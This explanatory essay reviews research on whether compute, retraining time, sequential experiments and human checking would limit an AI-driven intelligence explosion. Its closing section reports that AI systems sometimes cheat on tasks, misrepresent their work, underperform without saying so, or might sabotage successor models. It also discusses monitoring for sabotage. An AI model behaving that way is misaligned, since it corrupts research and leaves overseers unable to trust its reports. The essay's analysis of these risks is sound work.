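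The first row uses the August medians. At ρ = −0.2, acceleration stops once labour has grown about fivefold, when progress is only 4% faster than at the start. If r starts at 3 because ideas get harder to find more slowly, acceleration continues until labour has grown about 3,000-fold, when progress is still only twice as fast as at the start. Davidson couldn't tell where Erdil and Barnett got their claim that an explosion would fizzle out within an order of magnitude. The last column supports the claim for an r of 1.2 but not for an r of 3.

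The result also depends on the starting point from which growth in research labour is measured. Davidson defends equal weights because AI companies today want both more good researchers and more compute, so growth should be measured from today's human workforce. Davidson and Houlden's ASARA would immediately multiply that workforce by 900. At ρ = −0.2, this alone would cut r from 1.2 to about 0.5, and progress would jump and then begin to slow down. A bottleneck may therefore allow a large initial jump but still prevent an explosion. If r started at 3, the jump would cut it to about 1.2, and labour could grow another 3.5-fold before acceleration stopped.

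### Has either input ever run out?

In the discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the CES model. He said that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet helped start the deep learning boom, while research labour had grown by three or four. He argued that if the two were strong complements, whichever was scarcer should have become a hard limit at some point, making more of the other almost useless, but neither has.

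Under the formula, the alternative has an odd implication. Suppose ρ is −0.4, labour and compute matter equally today, and there was ten thousand times less compute per researcher in 2012 than today. Then doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have made progress less than 2% faster.

Davidson found this compelling as an objection to the simple model, and took it as further reason to put ρ above −0.2 if the second input is raw compute. But Davidson thinks a more realistic model would replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. If each one uses 1% as much compute as the largest training run, the number is

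E = 100 × total compute / compute used by the frontier run

A company with five times the compute of its largest run could do 500 experiments that each use 1% of that run's compute. The number of such experiments, E, has changed much less than total compute or the size of the largest run, because both have grown enormously and E depends on their ratio. Davidson guesses that E has shrunk a little over a decade. Labour has grown perhaps a hundredfold, or tenfold after allowing for crowding and a fall in average quality. Even a ρ of −0.4 is compatible with a tenfold change, because if labour and experiments mattered equally at the start of the decade, doubling the number of researchers at the end would still make progress about 20% faster.

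This answer means accepting much of the sceptics' case. Better software doesn't change E, so the argument that experiments will need less compute fails in the version of the model that Davidson finds more plausible. A company could avoid the problem for a while by reducing the compute needed to run its best model instead of making it more capable, which would also let it run more copies.

Davidson thinks the best argument against this version is another one from Greenblatt, who imagines a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens. They think ten times more slowly, and the best of them are only as good as OpenAI's median researcher. Greenblatt expects that this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly. It would be surprising if faster and better thinking helped so much up to the human level and then stopped helping exactly there. Davidson replies that one can check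 for such a coincidence. If experiments were the bottleneck only at the human level, the aliens would have more compute than they could use, whereas human researchers keep asking for more. Even so, Davidson suspects the aliens could still use extra compute, by searching automatically through many designs or running every test at full scale.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Estimating how well research labour can substitute for compute requires their prices as well as the amounts used. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers, so a company would buy more of it per researcher even if the two were fairly strong complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore compared quantities with prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assembled 27 observations, each for one company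 in one year, from financial statements, job postings, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute. If companies minimise costs, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise compute per employee by a percentage equal to the elasticity of substitution.

They fitted two models. One uses research compute itself as the second input, and the other uses the number of near-frontier experiments.

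| Data used | Elasticity with research compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two main estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute imply opposite conclusions. If the elasticity is 2.58, labour replaces compute easily. The other estimate is −0.10, which the model doesn't allow because it is negative, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

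Whitfill and Wu explain the difference by how prices changed. Compute became cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to wages. Since companies spent a growing share on compute even as these experiments became more expensive, research labour probably can't replace the compute they need.

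Davidson's range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This range lies between the two main estimates and outside the margin of error of both. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but one of those results, 0.89, is below 1, while the estimate of 2.58 is above it. An elasticity of 0.89 would make labour and compute weak complements, with a ρ of about −0.12.

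The data on research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu had one figure, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which leaves little independent variation to estimate the elasticity from. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. They defend it by arguing that if the first model were correct, controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the answer. But errors in the training figures also appear on both sides, so they could have changed the answer even if the first model were correct.

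Whitfill and Wu also prove that if the elasticity is below 1, growth can become explosive only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI. But the proof is about acceleration that never ends. At ρ = −0.05, the elasticity is below 1, but the ceiling on the pace of progress is about a million times today's, and other limits would probably take effect first.

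Work from 2026 hasn't filled the gap. Tadepalli accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves it out of the model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The condition depends partly on how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, but the paper reports "almost no evidence" on this, because studies of how much AI helps researchers don't measure capability gains in a usable form.

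Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, wrote in September 2026 that there was "mixed evidence" on whether compute could be a bottleneck. Citing Whitfill and Wu, they wrote that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. That conclusion relies on the weaker of the two estimates. They consider it unclear whether experiments do need proportionally more compute, because this depends on how far researchers can learn to extrapolate from small experiments.

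## Training time, experiments in sequence and checking

Some parts of research take time even when labour and compute are plentiful. A new model needs months of training, some experiments can't start until others have finished, and someone has to check the results. Davidson and colleagues compare three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development, and the loops differ most in their delays.

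In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and post-training methods. The main delay is training a frontier model, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines TSMC uses). A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but adopting a new manufacturing technology takes months, and printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories, and building a new factory takes years.

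| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, loop alone | Chance when combined with the loops above | Room for improvement, loop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | – | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 75% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 90% | 5 orders of magnitude |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate on their own. Doubling all the inputs to hardware research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, and twice as many robots can build twice as many robots even if nobody improves the design. The estimated odds for the loops come from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a companion piece by the same authors that Forethought labels a rough research note. These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other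 human obstacles. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be more than 80%. The combined estimate is lower, at 75%, which makes sense only if the same mistake could spoil both estimates.

Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, progress accelerates only once AI has taken over all three loops, starting from about the pace of 2020 to 2024. In the rapid one, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before software progress slows. In the "bumpy" one, which lies in between, a software explosion stalls after about three orders of magnitude of improvement. Progress then continues through better chips and more factories, somewhat slowly at first and eventually very fast.

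Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so three orders of magnitude amount to three years of progress. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives a similar figure for the first year at its median values, and its pace is also falling by the end of that year. The bumpy scenario, in which a bottleneck in software research delays most of the explosion until hardware catches up, therefore deserves attention.

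The delay would also affect who is in control. A software explosion needs only existing chips and algorithms, so it would probably happen in the United States and could concentrate power in a single company. An explosion driven by advances in chip technology would also depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed new factories would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

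### Retraining

Training time is the second of two major obstacles that Eth and Davidson identify. If each generation of AI can design a successor only somewhat better than itself, and each successor takes three months to train, there can be at most four generations a year, however fast the researchers think.

Developers can get around this by improving a model without retraining it. They can implement and test some post-training changes in a day, and Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that selected changes of this kind improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. But Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from such changes, after which the time needed to train new models would again limit the speed of progress.

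The other way is to make training runs shorter. Suppose runs take two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A company could put the whole gain into a more capable model, or split it and train a model 10 times larger in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson point out that companies already choose how long their runs last. They weigh the benefits of finishing early against the drawbacks, and finishing early is worth a lot more when a model would be out of date within weeks.

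If every run is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, the total time is finite. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, it fits into 8 months. However, efficiency gains that a company uses to shorten runs aren't available for making the model better, and r has to stay above 1 without them. Eth and Davidson accept that it might not, and call this an open question.

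In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. Without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double a sixth time to halve the length of a training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally larger in more extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two.

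A simple spreadsheet model in the same note gives a much longer delay. It assumes that AI research has just become fully automated and that software progress is already about ten times as fast as before. It also assumes that the company uses half its compute for research and half to keep training its model. The table shows how long the model takes to reach infinite capability, which again stands for whatever limit comes first.

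| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The two methods give different results because they assume different lengths for training runs when full automation arrives. The 20% figure assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, so runs are already short by then. The spreadsheet assumes that runs still take 100 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely in that case, unless improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

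Davidson and Houlden adopt the gradual version in their August paper. In a variant of their simulation, the length of a training run has to halve each time the pace of progress doubles. The chance of three years of progress within one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without, and the chance of ten years of progress is 19% with retraining and 17% without. Differences this small may be noise, but retraining needn't lower the odds, because a company has time for longer runs again when progress slows, which makes the slowdown gentler as well as the speed-up.

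But the variant applies its rule only after ASARA's initial jump in speed, and at the median values that jump accounts for nearly all of the acceleration. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the jump already allows for training time. By their rule, an eightfold jump would require runs eight times shorter, or 11 days instead of three months. Even at the faster pace, an eightfold gain in training efficiency would take two or three months. A company that hadn't shortened its runs beforehand would lose a good part of the first year's gains. That would be a serious delay, but it wouldn't stop progress.

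Chan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that training runs could take three months or more. They said they had no direct evidence on how much such processes limit progress, and that it was unclear how much the workarounds could help.

### Experiments that have to wait for one another

The same problem can arise on a smaller scale within research. If the design of each experiment depends on the result of the last, adding chips and researchers doesn't make it possible to run them all at once. In the discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson concedes that this could limit the speed of progress even when compute is plentiful. Greenblatt's argument that neither labour nor compute has ever run out doesn't address this concern, because the limit is on how many experiments can be run one after another in a day.

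Davidson sketches a limit under which more research effort speeds up progress roughly in proportion at first, then helps less and less, until a tenfold speed-up is practically out of reach. Davidson doesn't believe the limit is that strict. Applied to other sciences, it would imply that expanding research becomes useless beyond some point, which no field has yet reached. It also ignores how much better and faster experiments could become. Still, Davidson expects the limit to apply to some extent.

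A simple calculation suggests that waiting for results could matter a good deal. If a researcher spends half of each cycle thinking and half waiting for a result, thinking 30 times as fast makes the whole cycle only 1.9 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden credit faster thinking with a 5.5-fold gain. With the same 30-fold speed-up, a gain that large would require waiting to take up no more than about 15% of the original cycle.

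Real researchers can do other work while they wait, and a company can often finish an experiment sooner by giving it more chips. An experiment with 1% of the compute of a three-month training run would take less than a day if it could use all the same chips. The company could then run a hundred of these in three months, each building on the last. Having to run experiments in sequence becomes a separate limit only when extra chips no longer speed up a single experiment.

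### Who checks the results?

Checking is the work of establishing that a research result is correct and means what it appears to mean. Forethought's papers mention parts of this work but never model it as a separate input. Eth and Davidson count debugging, monitoring experiments and analysing results as labour that AI would supply in abundance. Davidson and colleagues say AI will probably take over chip research later than software research, partly because hardware experiments are physical, which makes it harder to tell automatically whether the research has succeeded. Davidson and Houlden's model has only labour and compute as inputs, and their simulations leave out pauses for human understanding or safety.

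This follows from the definition of ASARA. A system that can do all the work of AI research can also check it, so checking is part of research labour. But a company might well automate everything else first, because it can't yet trust AI to judge its own results. The papers' forecasts would then start from a point the company hadn't reached.

Tadepalli's model can show what difference this would make, although Tadepalli doesn't apply it to checking. It divides research into many tasks. Here α is the share of the tasks that AI can do, so it no longer means the weight of an input as it did in the earlier formulas. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, says how well more work on some tasks can make up for less on others. At σ = 0 it can't make up for it at all. If AI labour is unlimited and the number of people stays fixed, research output can't exceed

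(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the same people would produce without AI.

Suppose only people can do the checking, which is the last 10% of research, so α is 0.9. All the researchers switch to checking, and ten times as much of it gets done. At σ = 0, total output can rise at most tenfold. At higher values of σ, the company can produce more by checking each result less.

| σ | Ceiling on research output | Output with 900 times as much AI labour | Human checking per unit of output at the ceiling |
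|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 0.2 | 18 times | 18 times | 56% of the original level |
| 0.61 | 366 times | 200 times | 2.7% of the original level |

Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61 and a range from 0 to 0.83. The central value comes from a model of automation across the whole economy and seems high for checking. It implies that a company could need only a thirty-seventh of the human checking per unit of research if AI did enough of everything else. That may be true of routine engineering, where mistakes soon show up, but it is less plausible for a result that the next generation of models will depend on.

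The pace of progress rises by less than research output. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 for parallel effort, an output ceiling of 366 (σ = 0.61) would let progress go up to about 35 times as fast, and a ceiling of 18 (σ = 0.2) up to about 6 times. Their median for the jump from ASARA is 8 times. Human checking would therefore hardly restrict the jump at σ = 0.61, but at σ = 0.2 it would keep progress below their median even if experiment compute were no problem. In either case, progress would eventually slow down if the human share stayed at 10%, because output would be stuck below the ceiling while ideas got harder to find.

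Tadepalli expects the human share to keep shrinking. Each halving would raise the ceiling about sixfold at σ = 0.61 and 2.4-fold at σ = 0.2. To estimate how fast the share will shrink, Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes AI can do every task up to a certain length. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work. But people may keep a task for themselves because they don't trust AI with it, even if it takes only an hour. The estimate doesn't account for such tasks, and checking may include many of them.

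### How cheap checking might be

AI research is easier to check than most research. Chan and colleagues point out that it has many clear measures of success, and that AI agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their work. Checking a claim that a new method reaches the same score with half the compute mostly means running the method. This matters because Tadepalli finds that efficiency gains, which are the easiest to measure this way, are more likely to limit an explosion than the range of tasks AI can do.

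People also seem to be supervising less. By Anthropic's count, AI systems did 26% of its R&D work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. If the human share falls this quickly, it might not be a bottleneck for long. But AI was already writing more than 80% of the company's approved code in May. The two figures measure different things, but together they suggest that delegating code-writing to AI has been much easier than delegating supervision. The 26% figure also doesn't show how reliable this work is. People may supervise less because the results have proved sound, or because there are too many to review.

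Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. A system might also do worse work than it could without saying so. Automatic tests would be of limited use in catching this, because a poor result may look like an honest failure. Using other AI systems as checkers adds labour, but it helps only if they don't share the faults of the systems they check.

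Checking also affects training. Models increasingly learn from their own attempts at problems, which works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* acknowledges that once AI surpasses people, it will have no better human work to learn from, and that having to create better data from scratch will slow an explosion. It argues that this is unlikely to prevent an explosion, because training on a model's own attempts can already produce data of superhuman quality. The argument is most convincing for mathematics and code, and least convincing for subjects such as biology, where feedback from the real world can be slow and expensive.

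A company can also skip some of the checking, but not the training or experiments. This would keep research fast for a while, at the risk of building new models on mistakes or on sabotage by earlier ones. Eth and Davidson instead suggest that companies should not let software progress exceed a set pace, for example five times the recent pace, without precautions that include monitoring AI systems for sabotage and getting outside approval for high-stakes decisions. Companies that followed this advice would sometimes have to wait for people. Davidson and Houlden's forecast assumes no such pauses, so it would be too fast for these companies.
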